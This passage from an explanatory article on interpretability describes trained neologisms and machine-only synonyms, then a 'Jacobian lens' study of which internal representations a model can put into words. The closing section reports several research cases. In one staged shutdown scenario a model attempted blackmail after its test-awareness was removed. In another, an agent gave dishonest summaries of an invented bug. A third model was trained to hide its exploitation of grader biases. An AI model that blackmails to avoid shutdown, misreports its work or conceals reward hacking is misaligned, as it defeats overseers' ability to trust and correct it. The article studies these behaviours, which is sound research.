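| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| **Average** | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words worked well except for long answers, and most of the model's descriptions of them had a similar effect. The exception was its description of the word for frequent use of "like". The model followed the word itself fully, but the description achieved only a third of the effect, so a model can use a concept that it describes badly.

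Some synonyms were odd. In an early experiment, the model gave "lack" as a synonym for the single-sentence word. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. "Lack" also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger model that had never been given the neologism, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such a word a *machine-only synonym*, because it reliably produces the behaviour although people would not connect the two. Both models come from Google, so they may share a quirk of their training data. A person might also guess that a "lack answer" leaves something out, but few people would read it as a request for brevity.

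These synonyms show a limit of plug-in evaluation, which measures how a description affects a model, not what it tells a person. "Lack" can pass the test and still mislead a reader. A description can also pass without matching the concept, since many different instructions would shorten an answer.

All seven concepts in the table have ordinary names, so the researchers could recognise a good description. Another experiment comes closer to a concept without a name. Hewitt and colleagues trained one word for answers that a stronger Gemini model would consider more probable, another for shorter answers and a third for answers with more numbers, and could then ask for combinations of the three. Showing the model examples in the prompt generally failed to convey the first concept. People can therefore use a new word to ask for something they would struggle to define, but this doesn't tell them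 what it is.

### Which representations can a model put into words?

A model can only describe a concept if something in its activations can reach its output as words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), researchers at Anthropic looked for activations of this kind in several Claude models. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer affects what the model is likely to say, either immediately or later in the text. For layer ℓ they computed

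J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

where h_ℓ stands for the activations at that layer and h_final for those at the last layer. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that the model uses to score its next word gives one direction for each entry in its vocabulary.

Averaging separates a general readiness to output a word from an effect in one context. If a change in some direction raises the score of "spider" by 3 in one text and by 1 in another, its average effect is 2. A change that raises the score by 4 in one text and lowers it by 4 in another has an average effect of 0, so the lens doesn't detect it.

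Typically, only about 25 of these directions are strongly active at once. The *J-space* is the set of all vectors that can be made by adding together a small number of these directions with positive weights. The researchers split an activation vector into the part that lies in the J-space and the rest.

The researchers tested the directions by swapping one for another. The model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component with an equal amount of "ant", the answer changed to "6". On 50 questions that each needed one unspoken step, such swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

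These results don't show that the J-space has a special role, because other parts of the activations might work just as well. To test this, the researchers built a vector for each concept by averaging activations, without using the lens, and swapped the vector's parts separately. In one task, the model had to name something it had chosen, such as a sport, and the swap succeeded if the new item was among the model's five most probable words. In the other, the model had to answer a question that depended on an unspoken step, and the swap succeeded if the answer fitted the new item.

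| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Unspoken step |
|---|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept's vector | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the vector | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part makes up only 6–7% of the vector's variance in the first task and 10–15% in the second, yet it produces most of the vector's effect in both. The last row suggests that the rest of the vector acts mainly by changing the J-space in later layers.

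Other tasks hardly involve the J-space. The researchers showed the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked what language the passage was in, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The model also broke lines of text at the right width, but numbers appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked how long a line was.

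Removing the ten most active directions at each word had equally uneven effects. With the heaviest removal, accuracy fell almost to zero on questions with an unspoken step but barely changed on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment judgements. This result is better evidence that much of the model's processing lies outside the J-space than the J-space's small share of total variance (at most 10%), because a component with little variance can still have a large effect, as the table shows.

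The researchers compare the J-space to the *global workspace*, a neuroscientific theory that information becomes conscious when it is available to many parts of the brain at once. They take no position on whether models have experiences. They acknowledge that the comparison is incomplete, because the theory relies on signals that circulate between brain regions, while a transformer passes information through its layers only once for each word.

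The method is of limited use for communicating about unnamed concepts because it assigns a direction only to concepts that have a name, and in its basic form the name has to be a single entry in the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, appears as two separate words. A language model's equivalent of AlphaZero's queen sacrifice might appear as several loosely related words or not at all. The binding problem also applies, because a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. The researchers also couldn't interpret some readouts, and they don't know whether these are noise or concepts they failed to recognise.

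### Relying on a model's own account

The swaps give some reason to take a model's account of its concepts seriously, since the directions that control what it reports also affect how it reasons. A training experiment supports the same link, because changing what a model would say also changed how it behaved. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write honest reflections whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for them. They then tested it without interruptions, on transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to summarise its progress. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they removed 176 directions for words such as "honestly" and "ethical", the score rose to 0.22.

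A model's stated reason can also be a real but partial cause of its behaviour. In a staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did so in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it mentioned in its reasoning that the situation was a test. Removing directions for words such as "fake" and "simulation" cut these mentions to 3% of runs, and the model then attempted blackmail 13 times. Recognising the test had contributed to its restraint, but it still declined in most cases, often on ethical grounds.

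However, a model's account can cover only what the model is able to report. After the swap from Spanish to French, the model named the wrong language for text it could still continue in Spanish. That mismatch came from an artificial edit, and the model's unedited answers were correct. But it shows that the process that names a concept can go wrong while the process that uses it still works, so a fluent description may not be complete. A model that reports no concept of a certain kind may still use one that never reaches the J-space.

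A model may also leave out something it could put into words. When the researchers made Sonnet 4.5 begin an answer by choosing an option it had earlier rejected, the word "BUT" became prominent in the lens, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option. They also examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of its grading system and to conceal this aim. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens even when the user asked it to multiply 17 by 23. Here the lens showed more than the answer did, but the researchers already knew which words to look for.

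A model's description of an unnamed concept can't be checked against a dictionary or a list of expected words. Researchers could instead give the description to people who haven't seen the training examples and ask them to predict which new cases the model will treat as instances of the concept. "A lack of detail" might pass this test where "lack" alone would fail. If people predict no better with the description than without it, the description has not yet conveyed the concept.
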